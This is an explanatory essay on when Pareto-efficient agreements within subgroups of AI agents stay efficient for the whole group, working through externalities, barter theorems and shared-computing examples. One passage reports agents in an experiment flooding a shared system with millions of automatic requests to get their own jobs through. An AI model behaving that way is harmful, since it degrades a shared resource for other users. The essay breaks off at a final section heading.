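# Whether agreements that are efficient within subgroups of AI agents stay efficient for the whole group

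## What does efficiency mean for a subgroup, and what does it mean for the whole group?

Economists use Pareto efficiency to judge how well a group has done with the options open to it. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one member of the group better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto-efficient, or simply efficient, when no Pareto improvement is feasible. Whether an outcome is efficient therefore depends on who counts as a member. For example, two companies can sign a contract that neither could improve without hurting the other, but that harms a neighbour who took no part in the talks, even though the companies could have avoided the harm at little expense. The contract is efficient for the companies but may well be inefficient for the three parties together. The same can happen wherever people, firms or machines make agreements in small groups.

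The question now arises for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person or a firm with little supervision. Companies already let such agents negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In the trial markets of Anthropic's *Project Deal* and *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded for the company's employees and represented both sides of each deal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) treats it as plausible that dealings between agents will outnumber all dealings that involve people before anyone understands what makes them go well. An agent that buys for a firm talks to a few sellers, not to everyone the purchase affects, and often nobody could bring all those parties together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out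 that agents can be well aligned with the parties they act for and still end up in conflict if those parties' interests diverge.

### Payoffs, outcomes and Pareto improvements

In game theory, an agent is anyone or anything that chooses among actions and fares better or worse depending on what all the agents choose. Its payoff is a number for how well it fares. For an AI agent, the payoff that matters belongs to the person or firm it represents, and the agent may know this only roughly. In Project Swap, where employees exchanged books, each participant chatted with the AI model Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. The agent's ranking of the books then matched the person's own ranking on 61% of pairs of books. A trade can therefore look efficient by the agents' estimates when the people they represent could still gain from a different one.

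An outcome is a full list of what every agent does, and the feasible set contains all the outcomes the agents could bring about together. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for language models that negotiate, similarly describes agreements as points in a space with one dimension for each issue. A negotiation might cover only a price, or it might cover a salary, a start date and a bonus. Each party also has an outside option, the best it could get without a deal, and a deal is worth making only if every party strictly prefers it to that option. Such a deal is a Pareto improvement on no deal for the parties who make it.

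Efficiency can be weak or strong. An outcome is weakly efficient if no feasible change makes everyone strictly better off. It is strongly efficient if no feasible change helps one agent without hurting another. Suppose agents A and B can divide ten hours of computer time, and A can use at most six. If A takes six hours and the other four go to waste, the division is weakly efficient, because A already has all it can use and no other division would make both agents strictly better off. It is not strongly efficient, because B could have the four wasted hours without hurting A. From here on, "efficient" alone means strongly efficient.

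Many outcomes can be efficient at once, and some of them are grossly unfair. If A and B divide ten hours, giving A six and B four is efficient, but so is giving them five each or giving B all ten, because any hour A gained would come out of B's share. The Pareto criterion doesn't measure how evenly an outcome treats people or whether the starting point was legitimate. *Economics as a moral science* (Crooked Timber, 2013) raises this objection against economists who regard the criterion as beyond dispute. The criterion also leaves most choices undecided. Public policies usually hurt some people to benefit others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that the Pareto principle doesn't rank the options in those cases. Efficiency is therefore only a small point in an outcome's favor, although inefficiency is a fairly serious flaw, because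 someone could have had more without anyone else having less.

### A shared computing system

Suppose that several pairs of AI agents use one computing system, and that the two agents in each pair work for different firms. Each pair agrees on a level *a* of joint activity, for instance how many jobs it runs per hour, and splits the resulting payoff equally. If the two agents fail to agree, their level is zero. The payoff of a pair is

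12*a* − *a*² − *c* × (the sum of the other pairs' levels).

The term 12*a* is the value of the activity, and *a*² is the pair's own cost, which grows faster than the activity. The last term is what the pair loses because other pairs load the system. The pair bears this loss even when it runs nothing itself.

The number *c* measures the externality, which is the effect of one subgroup's actions on the payoffs of agents outside it. A subgroup, which game theorists usually call a coalition, is some but not all of the agents, able to agree on joint action. When *c* = 0, the pairs do not affect one another, and when *c* = 2, each unit of activity by one pair lowers every other pair's payoff by 2. A negative *c* would mean that the pairs help one another, for example by storing results that all can reuse. *The Problem of Externalities*, a chapter on public finance, warns that the definition textbooks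 often use, effects on third parties, is too imprecise for policy because almost any important activity in an interdependent economy affects somebody else. The model avoids this problem by specifying who affects whom and by how much.

A similar situation arose in an experiment described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, in which Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with finite bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded the system with automatic requests, 30 times per second, to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The agents made no pairwise agreements, so the experiment illustrates only the externality.

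This numerical example of the formula uses three pairs, *c* = 2, and arbitrary levels rather than the levels the pairs would settle on.

| Pair | Level *a* | 12*a* − *a*² | Loss from the other pairs | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 27 | 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 | 21 |
| C | 1 | 11 | 2 × (2 + 3) = 10 | 1 |

Each agent receives half of its pair's payoff. If pair A raises its level from 2 to 3, its payoff rises from 12 to 19, while pairs B and C lose 2 each and C ends up with a negative payoff. This is a Pareto improvement for the two agents in A but not for all six agents.

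### Two meanings of "efficient for a subgroup"

Whether the members of a subgroup could do better depends on which alternatives they compare. They might compare every feasible outcome, including those in which outsiders behave differently, or only the outcomes they can bring about themselves. Let *s* be the actions of the subgroup's members and *t* the actions of the outsiders, so that an outcome is (*s*, *t*) and agent *i*'s payoff is *uᵢ*(*s*, *t*).

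- The outcome is efficient for the subgroup over all outcomes if there is no feasible (*s*′, *t*′) with *uᵢ*(*s*′, *t*′) ≥ *uᵢ*(*s*, *t*) for every member *i* and a strict inequality for at least one.
- The outcome is locally efficient for the subgroup if there is no *s*′ open to its members with *uᵢ*(*s*′, *t*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*s*, *t*) for every member *i* and a strict inequality for at least one.

The formulas differ only in the outsiders' actions, which may change to *t*′ in one and stay at *t* in the other. In the shared system with *c* = 2, pair A does best when B and C are idle, so no outcome in which another pair is active can be efficient for A over all outcomes. B likewise does best when A is idle, so no outcome can pass this test for both pairs. Local efficiency requires only that A choose the best level for itself, given the levels of B and C. The outcome in the table fails even this weaker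 test, because A gains by moving from 2 to 3.

An outcome is globally efficient if no feasible change in the agents' actions would be a Pareto improvement for the whole group. If every agent belongs to some subgroup, and the outcome is efficient for each subgroup over all outcomes, then it is also globally efficient, because a change that helped some agent and hurt nobody would be a Pareto improvement for that agent's subgroup. Local efficiency does not guarantee global efficiency, because the members of a subgroup ignore outsiders' payoffs and don't consider changes that would need outsiders to act differently.

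Real negotiations produce local efficiency at best, because the parties to a deal can sign only for themselves. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, describe negotiation as taking place in rooms. Everyone starts in one room, and groups may leave for rooms of their own. The players in a room can agree on a joint plan and enforce it among themselves, but they must choose it independently of what happens in the other rooms. For a given division into groups, an outcome has what Ray and Vohra call the best response property if no group can do better by changing its own part while all the other groups stick to theirs. Every group is then locally efficient at once. Their definition uses the weak version of efficiency, which rules out only changes that make every member of a group strictly better off. Which version is used makes no difference when members can pay one another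 small amounts, since a member who gains can pass a little to the rest. It also makes no difference in the shared system, where the equal split means that both agents in a pair gain or lose together.

If every agent is alone in its room, the outcomes with the best response property are the Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. If all the agents share one room, there are no outsiders, and the outcomes with this property are the ones that are efficient for the whole group. This section is concerned with divisions between these extremes, where agents cooperate within their own room but not across rooms.

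Recent work on AI uses much the same structure. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of automation, considers a coalition of firms that choose their automation rates to maximise their combined profit, while each remaining firm maximises its own. In that model, a firm that automates reduces demand for its rivals' products, and an agreement between the firm and its own workers cannot address this harm because the rivals are not part of the agreement. *TradeWar* (2026) is a benchmark in which six AI agents act for countries and negotiate over tariffs and market shares. Its rules allow only bilateral agreements, which take effect when both parties sign, so no agreement includes all six countries. A country can negotiate with several partners, so the subgroups overlap, which a simple division into separate groups does not capture.

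### Transfers, total surplus and binding agreements

A transfer is a payment in something that all the agents value equally, so gains can move from one to another. In the numerical case above, pair A gains 7 when it raises its level to 3, and the other pairs lose 4 between them. If A pays 2 to B and 2 to C, it keeps 3. With these payments, the change is a Pareto improvement for all the agents, although the change alone was not.

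Total surplus, the sum of all agents' payoffs, rises in this case from 34 to 37. When agents can make unlimited transfers, an outcome is efficient if and only if it maximizes total surplus, because any outcome with a larger total could, with suitable payments, leave everyone better off. Without transfers, the outcome with the highest total is still efficient, but many outcomes with lower totals may be efficient too. Total surplus is therefore a convenient measure for experiments. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied three-player games in which people traded coloured chips with the help of an AI model, and scored each group by its surplus as a share of the maximum possible. This game also has an externality, because each trade changes what two players hold and therefore which trades remain open to the third.

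A higher total does not mean that everyone has gained. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers. The standard reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the Pareto test is enough if the winners do pay, and the losers are still worse off if they do not. Pairs B and C are worse off after A's expansion until they are compensated.

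All this assumes that agents keep their word. A binding agreement is one that the parties are certain to carry out once they sign it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies both binding and non-binding deals in a board game where two AI agents need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. In one version, an agent promises to supply chips for its partner's later moves and can break the promise. In another, software moves the chip automatically, and an agent that cannot supply it scores zero. A third kind of contract lets an agent pledge up to 20 of its final points to its partner, which is a transfer in the sense above.

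Economists often assume that agreements will be enforced so that they can study something else. Ray and Vohra (2013), in their survey *Coalition Formation*, assume that a coalition can carry out whatever its members agree to, and study which coalitions form. The same assumption is useful for comparing local with global efficiency, because it rules out broken promises as the cause of any remaining loss. It is easier to defend for some agreements than for others. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, rival firms cannot observe or verify one another's automation rates, so they have no practical way to write a binding private agreement about them.

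## When does efficiency inside subgroups carry over to the whole group?

An outcome that is efficient for a subgroup over all outcomes is also efficient for any larger group, with one small exception. This guarantee has little practical value because real negotiations achieve at most local efficiency, which carries over only under further conditions. Economists worked out the best-known of these conditions by studying barter, where whether efficiency carries over depends heavily on how much the traders' holdings overlap.

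### Adding agents to the group

An outcome *x* is weakly efficient for a subgroup *S* over all feasible outcomes if none of them makes every member of *S* strictly better off. Such an outcome is also weakly efficient for any larger group *T* that contains *S*, including the whole group. If it were not, some feasible outcome *y* would make every agent in *T* strictly better off, including every member of *S*, which contradicts the weak efficiency of *x* for *S*.

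Suppose that *x* is strongly efficient for *S* and that *y* is a Pareto improvement on it for *T*. Then nobody in *S* loses by the move to *y*. Nobody in *S* gains either, because *y* would then be a Pareto improvement for *S*, which the strong efficiency of *x* rules out. So every member of *S* is indifferent between *x* and *y*, and only members of *T* outside *S* gain. Strong efficiency therefore carries over from *S* to *T* unless there is a tie of this kind.

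Such a tie can arise with only two outcomes. Suppose agents A and B can run a joint job on either server 1 or server 2, while agent C can work only on server 2.

| Outcome | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B use server 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| A and B use server 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Using server 2 is efficient for A and B because they would gain nothing by moving, but their move to server 1 would help C without hurting anyone. This exception could easily be removed if A and B agreed to break ties in favor of outsiders, or if C paid them a little to move. If C can pay them, using server 2 is no longer efficient for A and B among all feasible outcomes, because they would be better off on server 1 with C's money.

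The same result exists in multi-objective optimization, the search for solutions that score well on several criteria at once. Each criterion corresponds to an agent's payoff, so adding a criterion is like adding an agent. Fliege (2006), in *The Effects of Adding Objectives to an Optimisation Problem*, shows that weakly efficient solutions stay weakly efficient when criteria are added. A strongly efficient solution stops being strongly efficient exactly when another solution ties with it on all the old criteria and beats it on the new one. If no two strongly efficient solutions tie on all the old criteria, they all stay strongly efficient, as Malinowska (2002) also notes in *Changes of the set of efficient solutions*.

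Adding a criterion can make an efficient option inefficient if another option ties with it on the existing criteria, which is easy to overlook. In *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, Emmerich and Deutz (2014) compare four cars, including a Lincoln that costs 60,000 euros and reaches 130 km/h and a BMW that costs 50,000 euros and reaches 210 km/h. The BMW beats the Lincoln on price and speed. When length is added, the Lincoln becomes efficient because it is the longest of the four, and the other three cars remain efficient. Emmerich and Deutz state that a new criterion always enlarges the efficient set, but this is not true in general. If there were also a longer BMW with the same price and speed, adding length would eliminate the shorter one.

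### How little this guarantees

An outcome can pass the subgroup's test and be terrible for everyone else. If A and B always want more, they pass the test by dividing everything in the world between themselves. This is efficient for the whole group because any gain for an outsider would come at A's or B's expense. Osborne makes the same point in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium* about a single person who owns all the world's goods. He prefers the term "Pareto stability" because "efficiency" suggests that the outcome is desirable.

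As a partial converse, *Existence, proper Pareto reducibility, and connectedness in multi-objective optimization* (Pourkarimi and Soleimani-damaneh, 2015) proves that, under convexity, every outcome that is weakly efficient for the whole group is strongly efficient for at least one subgroup or for the whole group. Convexity here means roughly that agents can mix any two feasible outcomes and that payoffs have no increasing returns. In the earlier example of ten hours of computer time, giving A six hours and wasting four is weakly efficient for A and B together and strongly efficient for A alone. An outcome can therefore be weakly efficient for the whole group even if it serves one member and ignores the rest.

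The test also excludes a smaller share of solutions as the group grows. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, counted the efficient solutions to random problems with ten yes-or-no decisions, each of which has 1,024 possible solutions. Fewer than 5% of solutions were efficient with two criteria, about half with seven, and over 99% with 20. The share rises because one solution dominates another only if it is at least as good on every criterion. If the criteria are independent and ties are negligible, the chance that one of two random solutions dominates the other is 1/2^(*m*−1) for *m* criteria, which is one half for two criteria and about one in 524,000 for 20.

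Real agents' interests are rarely independent, and Pareto improvements are more common when interests are aligned. But in a large group with unrelated interests and no transfers, almost anything the agents do may count as efficient. If unlimited transfers are possible, only the outcomes with the largest total surplus are efficient.

### Separate groups without externalities

Local efficiency carries over to the whole group if all the agents are divided into separate subgroups, no subgroup affects anyone outside it, and the subgroups cannot do anything jointly that they could not do separately. Any Pareto improvement for the whole group would then include a change inside some subgroup that helped at least one of its members and hurt none. That subgroup could have made the change on its own, so it would not have been locally efficient. The shared computing system with *c* = 0 meets these conditions.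 Each pair chooses level 6, which maximizes 12*a* − *a*² at 36, and the three pairs together earn 108, the most they can.

The last condition fails whenever something useful can pass from one subgroup to another. Suppose that A and B each value one more hour of computer time at 3, while C and D each value their last hour at 1. Neither pair can gain by trading hours internally, so both are locally efficient. Yet if C sold A an hour for 2, each of them would gain 1. A and C have not made this trade because they belong to different groups, so the outcome is inefficient even without an externality.

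### Trade in every possible small group

A fixed division into groups is an extreme case, since in many markets agents meet one partner after another and the groups overlap. Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, study an economy in which traders can barter in any group of up to *t* members. They call an allocation of goods *t*-wise optimal if no group of *t* traders could redistribute its current holdings so that one member gains and none loses. Pairwise optimality is the case *t* = 2. Each trader cares only about its own goods, so there are no externalities.

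Efficiency in every pair does not guarantee efficiency for the whole group, as their example with three traders and three goods shows. In the example, *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃* are the amounts of each good a trader holds.

| Trader | Holdings | Payoff formula | Payoff | Holdings after a three-way swap | New payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 2*x₁* + *x₂* | 3 | (2, 0, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 2*x₂* + *x₃* | 3 | (0, 2, 0) | 4 |
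| 3 | (1, 0, 1) | *x₁* + 2*x₃* | 3 | (0, 0, 2) | 4 |

Each trader holds one unit of its favorite good and one unit of its second choice. Trader 1 wants trader 3's unit of good 1, but the only other good it can offer is good 2, which trader 3 has no use for. The same problem prevents the other two pairs from trading. If all three traders meet, trader 1 can give its unit of good 2 to trader 2, trader 2 can give good 3 to trader 3, and trader 3 can give good 1 to trader 1. Each trader's payoff then rises from 3 to 4.

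Two pairwise trades could reach the same result, but only if one trader accepted a temporary loss. Trader 1 could swap its unit of good 2 for trader 2's unit of good 3. Good 3 is worthless to trader 1, so the value of its goods would fall from 3 to 2. It could then swap that unit for trader 3's unit of good 1, raising the value to 4. An agent that accepts only deals that benefit it immediately would refuse the first trade.

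A larger market doesn't help by itself either. Goldman and Starr point out that with several traders of each type, pairs still can't find an improving trade. They also use an earlier result that if any Pareto improvement exists, some group with no more members than there are goods can make one. With three goods, trade in all groups of three is therefore enough for efficiency, however many traders there are.

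### Money, middlemen and common exchange rates

Goldman and Starr report two theorems on when pairwise trade is enough to make an allocation efficient for the whole group. Trout Rader proved in 1968 that if one trader holds some of every good, an allocation that no pair can improve is globally efficient. Allan Feldman proved in 1973 that the same is true if every trader holds some of the same good. Both conditions apply to the holdings at which trade stops, so Feldman's condition fails if a trader who started with plenty of the common good has run out by then.

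Suppose each of the three traders also has two units of money, the common good, and each unit adds 1 to anyone's payoff. Trader 2 buys good 2 from trader 1 for 1.5. Trader 1 values the good at 1 and trader 2 values it at 2, so each gains 0.5. Trader 3 then buys good 3 from trader 2, and trader 1 buys good 1 from trader 3, both at the same price. Each trade benefits both parties immediately. At the end, each trader has its two units of money back and the goods it would have received in the three-way swap.

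A trader who holds some of every good can act as a middleman. Suppose a fourth trader has one unit of each good and values them all equally. Trader 1 gives the middleman good 2 for good 1, trader 2 gives good 3 for good 2, and trader 3 gives good 1 for good 3. The middleman ends up with what it had at the start, and the other three have made their swap without trading directly with each other.

The general argument uses exchange rates. If every trader holds some money and no pair can improve its position, then all holders of a good must value a little of it at the same amount of money per unit. Otherwise, a holder who valued it less would sell to one who valued it more. That amount is the price of the good. Traders who hold none of the good cannot value it above this price, since they have money and would buy some. At these prices, any bundle that a trader prefers to its own costs more, and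 any bundle it likes just as well costs at least as much. A Pareto improvement would therefore raise the total cost of everyone's bundles. But it would only redistribute the same goods, so the total cost cannot change, and no Pareto improvement exists.

Without the common good, the three traders' exchange rates are inconsistent. Trader 1 values a unit of good 1 at two units of good 2, trader 2 values a unit of good 2 at two units of good 3, and trader 3 values a unit of good 3 at two units of good 1. Multiplied together, these rates make a unit of good 1 worth eight units of good 1. No pair of traders can exploit the inconsistency, because no two traders hold the same two goods.

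Goldman and Starr extend both theorems to larger groups. Efficiency within every group of *t* traders implies global efficiency if one trader holds all but at most *t* − 2 of the goods, or if all but at most *t* − 2 of the traders hold some common good. For pairs, these conditions allow no exceptions and reduce to the theorems of Rader and Feldman. For groups of three, the middleman may lack one good, or one trader may lack the common good. Goldman and Starr also show that swapping the roles of traders and goods in the mathematics turns one condition into the other, so the middleman and money theorems are two versions of a single result. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the paper leaves open exactly which patterns of holdings guarantee global efficiency.

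The gaps matter because most people hold none of most goods, especially if the same item at a different place or date counts as a different good. Hardly any trader will hold everything, so money is the more realistic remedy. Ostroy and Starr observe in *Money and the Decentralization of Exchange* (1974) that without money, traders would need large amounts of data about who trades with whom, when, and what they want. A medium of exchange that everyone holds and accepts makes this communication unnecessary.

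The theorems describe the point at which pairs have nothing left to gain, but not whether trade ever reaches it. Feldman had each pair trade until it exhausted its gains before another pair traded. Deride, Jofré and Rockafellar (2023), in *Reaching an Equilibrium of Prices and Holdings of Goods*, use simpler trades, in which one agent buys some of a single good from another for money. Each agent has a price threshold for each good, which is the value to it of a little more of the good divided by the value to it of a little more money. When two agents' thresholds for a good differ, the agent with the higher one buys. Deride and colleagues prove that holdings and prices converge to an efficient outcome, provided that the trades keep involving all the agents and all the goods. In their simulations, the same starting holdings led to different efficient outcomes depending on who happened to meet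 whom.

The theorems require that every pair of agents can trade, including pairs from different circles of acquaintances. If A and B deal only with each other, and C and D do likewise, the hour of computer time goes unsold even if the agents can use money, because A and C never meet. A firm whose AI purchasing agent can contact only approved suppliers may miss such trades, even if each of its deals is efficient for the two parties.

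### Items that cannot be divided

The exchange-rate argument also assumes that traders can exchange goods in small amounts. When they cannot, pairwise trade can fail even if everyone has plenty of money. Suppose agent C needs both a block of computing time and a data license for a project worth 10, and either one alone is worthless to it. A owns the computing time, B owns the license, and each values what it owns at 3. C won't pay A for the computing time alone, or B for the license alone, so no pair can gain by trading. If all three sign one agreement and C pays each owner 4, A and B gain 1 each and C gains 2.

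Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, study software agents that exchange indivisible resources. They find that reaching an optimal allocation may take deals that involve any number of agents and resources at once. Simpler deals suffice in special cases. For example, agents can reach the optimum by moving one item at a time if each values a bundle at the sum of its values for the separate items and they can pay one another. But agents may still need complex deals under other restrictions that look just as strong, such as when each agent regards every bundle as either good enough or useless.

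A central procedure can find swaps among three or more agents that pairwise trading misses. When each agent owns one object, the standard procedure is top trading cycles, which *Minimally rational reallocation of objects* (2026) describes compactly. Every agent points to its favorite object, and every object points to its owner. Because the number of agents is finite, following the arrows must eventually lead back to an earlier point, so there is at least one loop. The agents in each loop take the objects they point to and leave, and the rest repeat the process with the remaining objects. The result is efficient for the whole group, and no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences.

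Requiring efficiency only in pairs can lead to this same procedure, top trading cycles. Ekici (2024), in *Pair-efficient reallocation of indivisible objects*, considers rules that never leave two agents who would both gain by swapping their objects. He also requires that no agent can profit from lying and that none ends up with something worse than it brought. If agents are never indifferent between objects, top trading cycles is the only rule that meets all three requirements. This is consistent with the three-trader example, where a single allocation was efficient in pairs but not globally, because Ekici's requirements apply to a rule, which has to meet them for every possible set of preferences. Mandal (2025), in *Efficient reallocation of indivisible resources*, stresses that the result depends on allowing all preferences and investigates whether efficiency in pairs is still enough when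 preferences are restricted.

Improving exchanges are harder to find when agents own several objects each. According to *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation* (2024), a group would need detailed information about its members' preferences over bundles and a way to coordinate intricate trades. Even with that information, finding a Pareto improvement, or certifying that there is none, takes a lot of computation. The paper uses a weaker standard, which excludes only improving cycles in which each agent gives up one object and receives one. Software agents may coordinate more easily than people do, but they would still need the information. If they knew people's preferences only as roughly as the agents in Project Swap did, they would probably miss some good cycles and propose some bad ones.

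### When actions affect outsiders

Every positive result about trade so far assumes no externalities, but local efficiency can carry over despite externalities in one notable class of games. In the games studied in *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2018), an agent's payoff depends on its own action and on the other agents' payoffs, but not directly on their actions. Envy and altruism can work this way, and so can an economy in which one firm's profits raise national income and with it the demand for other firms' products. Ray and Vohra prove that every Nash equilibrium of such a game is globally efficient, whether agents benefit or suffer from one another's success. Since a Nash equilibrium is efficient for each agent acting alone, this means that local efficiency carries over to the whole group.

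The proof requires that payoffs respond continuously to one another and that any list of actions lead to a single, bounded set of payoffs. Ray and Vohra do not suggest that such games are common. The shared computing system is not such a game when *c* = 2, because a pair's load slows the others down directly, regardless of the pair's own payoffs.

Externalities can also make a globally efficient outcome inefficient within a subgroup. Without externalities, this cannot happen, because a change that helped one member of a subgroup and hurt no other member would leave outsiders unaffected, and so would be a Pareto improvement for the whole group. With externalities, the same change can help the subgroup at outsiders' expense. Suppose that two subgroups each choose between restraint and heavy use of a common resource. They earn 3 each if both show restraint and 1 each if neither does. If only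 one shows restraint, it earns 0 and the other earns 4. Restraint by both is globally efficient, but it is not locally efficient for either subgroup, since each is tempted to switch to heavy use and earn 4 instead of 3.

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, finds a similar problem when one party, the principal, signs separate contracts with many agents. If each agent sees only its own offer, the inefficiency comes from externalities at the efficient outcome. At that outcome, the principal and one agent can gain by changing their own contract in a way that makes the other agents worse off. If the principal commits to contracts that everyone can observe, the inefficiency comes instead from how the contracts with other agents affect what an agent would get by refusing to sign.

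## How do effects on outsiders break it?

### Two groups that slow each other down

In a two-group version of the earlier example, groups A and B share the computing system, and each unit of one group's activity lowers the other group's payoff by 8. Each group is again a pair of agents that split its payoff equally. If A runs at level *a* and B at level *b*, A's payoff is 12*a* − *a*² − 8*b* and B's is 12*b* − *b*² − 8*a*.

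A cannot control *b*, so it treats its loss of 8*b* as fixed. A small increase in activity adds 12 − 2*a* per unit to A's payoff, so A gains by expanding until this reaches zero, at *a* = 6. B also settles on 6. Each group then gains 36 from its own activity and loses 48 from the other's, for a payoff of −12. Both groups are locally efficient. A group that shut down would do even worse, because it would give up the 36 and still lose the 48.

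To maximize total surplus, each group would also have to count the harm that each unit does to the other group. If that harm is *c* per unit, the two conditions differ only by *c*.

| Aim | Condition | Level when *c* = 8 | Payoff of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group maximizes its own payoff | 12 − 2*a* = 0 | 6 | −12 |
| Both groups maximize total surplus | 12 − 2*a* − *c* = 0 | 2 | 4 |

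At level 2, each group makes only 20 from its own activity but loses only 16 from the other group's activity. Both groups are better off by 16 than at level 6, but neither can achieve this gain alone.

Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, describe the same gap between two firms. An upstream firm sells its output at price *p*, and each unit costs a downstream firm α, for example through pollution. The upstream firm expands until its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, equals *p*. Total surplus is highest when marginal cost equals *p* − α, so the firm produces too much whenever α is above zero. (Their printed formula has the sign of α reversed, though their text correctly says that the firm should produce less.)

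This gap persists even when the players learn from experience. Scheid and colleagues also study a repeated version in which both players start without knowing the payoffs and learn by trial and error. Each player can learn to do almost as well as possible for itself, given what the other does. But if the upstream player's favorite action isn't part of the best joint outcome, the shortfall in total surplus grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

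### How the loss grows with the harm

For any *c*, level 6 leaves each group with 36 − 6*c*. The level that maximizes total surplus is 6 − *c*/2, which leaves each group with (6 − *c*/2)², or 36 − 6*c* + *c*²/4. Each group therefore loses *c*²/4 when both are only locally efficient. This loss formula holds for *c* up to 12. Above 12, the best level is zero and the loss is 6*c* − 36.

| Harm per unit, *c* | Payoff at level 6 | Best level | Payoff at best level | Loss per group |
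|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5.5 | 30.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 24 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | −12 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 | −36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Doubling the harm quadruples the loss. At *c* = 1, the groups still get more than 99% of the best possible payoff, but at *c* = 8 they would be better off without the system. A group that cuts back slightly from level 6 gives up almost nothing and saves the other group *c* per unit. Deeper cuts give up more per unit, so the net saving per unit falls steadily from *c* to zero at the best cut, *c*/2. The average net saving per unit over that cut is also *c*/2, so the loss from not cutting back is *c*²/4.

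Small harms can still add up if there are many groups. When each of *n* groups harms all the others, each unit of a group's activity does (*n* − 1)*c* of harm in total, and this replaces *c* in the formula for the loss. Two groups with *c* = 0.1 lose only 0.0025 each. With a hundred such groups, the total harm per unit is 9.9 and each group loses about 24.5, which leaves it with a payoff of −23.4 instead of the 1.1 it could have had. Someone who examined only two of these groups would conclude that the externality was negligible.

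It is less clear how common such harms are among software agents. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1998), in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, list two usual causes. Agents may use up a resource that others need, or their goals may conflict, so that one group moves the world further from another group's goals. But they also say that in many real problems with multiple agents, a group's value does not depend on what outsiders do, and their own algorithm assumes this.

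### Groups that help each other

If *c* is negative, each group's activity benefits the other. Each group's own condition does not contain *c*, so with *c* = −8 each still chooses level 6 and gets 84. Total surplus is highest at level 10, where each group would get 100. Each group again loses 16, but now because both groups do too little.

This kind of failure is easier to overlook because both groups are doing well. It can also grow without limit, because the best level of helpful activity keeps rising with the benefit unless something caps it, whereas harmful activity can't fall below zero.

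In Ma's (2024) vaccination model, for example, the chance of infection falls as more people get vaccinated, but one person's choice barely changes the total number vaccinated. People therefore weigh only their own protection against the side effects and inconvenience. Among software agents, Sandholm and colleagues attribute helpful effects on outsiders to partly overlapping goals. One group's work may bring the world closer to another group's goal, which the second group can then reach with less work.

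### Externalities that cause no inefficiency

An externality does not always make the outcome inefficient. Suppose the system caps each group's level at 1, while *c* is still 8. Without the cap, each group would choose 6, and total surplus would be highest at 2. With the cap, level 1 is best both for each group and for the two together. Each group gains 11 from its own activity and loses 8 from the other's, for a net gain of 3. No agreement between the groups could improve on this, because a small cut from level 1 would reduce the acting group's gain by 10 per unit and the other group's loss by only 8.

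The economists James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine drew this distinction in their 1962 article *Externality*. As Marciano (2010) recounts in *Why markets do not fail. Buchanan on voluntary cooperation and externalities*, they called an externality Pareto-relevant if changing the activity could benefit the affected party without hurting the acting party, even if the affected party has to pay compensation. Under the cap, the harm is real but not Pareto-relevant.

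Harm can also remain after the groups have captured every possible gain. Without a cap, each group still loses 16 at the efficient level of 2. At that level, one more unit benefits the group that runs it by 8 and harms the other group by 8, so changing the level would bring no further gain. Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that an external effect does not by itself justify intervention. The blog Knowledge Problem illustrates this with a gardener whose flowers delight the neighbors. The externality is Pareto-relevant if a neighbor offers 20 dollars and the gardener plants more, but not if the gardener has already planted as much as he or she cares to and just keeps the money.

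Choices that come in large steps can preserve efficiency, as a cap can. If each group must choose a whole number, cutting from 6 to 5 lowers its earnings from its own activity by 1, from 36 to 35, and reduces the harm to the other group by *c*. The locally efficient level therefore stays globally efficient if *c*, the harm per unit, is below 1.

Some harms are fixed once an activity starts. Suppose that if A runs any jobs, however many, B must pay 20 for equipment to shield its own work. Cutting back from 6 jobs to 5 would not help B. Shutting A down would save B 20 but cost A 36, so A's choice is efficient. If the equipment cost 50, shutting A down would raise total surplus by 14, but checking only small changes would miss this because no smaller cut would help anyone.

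People can disagree about the facts that determine whether an externality matters. Albrecht and Rajagopalan argue that people vaccinated against COVID-19 get most of the benefit themselves and may still transmit the infection, so the effect on others may not justify a mandate. Their argument is compatible with Ma's model, in which the size of the inefficiency depends on how much vaccination protects other people.

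Existing institutions may also have already dealt with part of the harm. Barnett and Yandle (2009), in *The End of the Externality Revolution*, recall that in the early 1970s they and other economists seemed to see external effects everywhere. They now think the profession overlooked property and liability rules that make decision-makers bear the costs they cause. For example, if A had to pay B 8 for each unit it ran, A's own condition would become 12 − 2*a* − 8 = 0, and it would choose level 2 unprompted.

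### Effects that work only through prices

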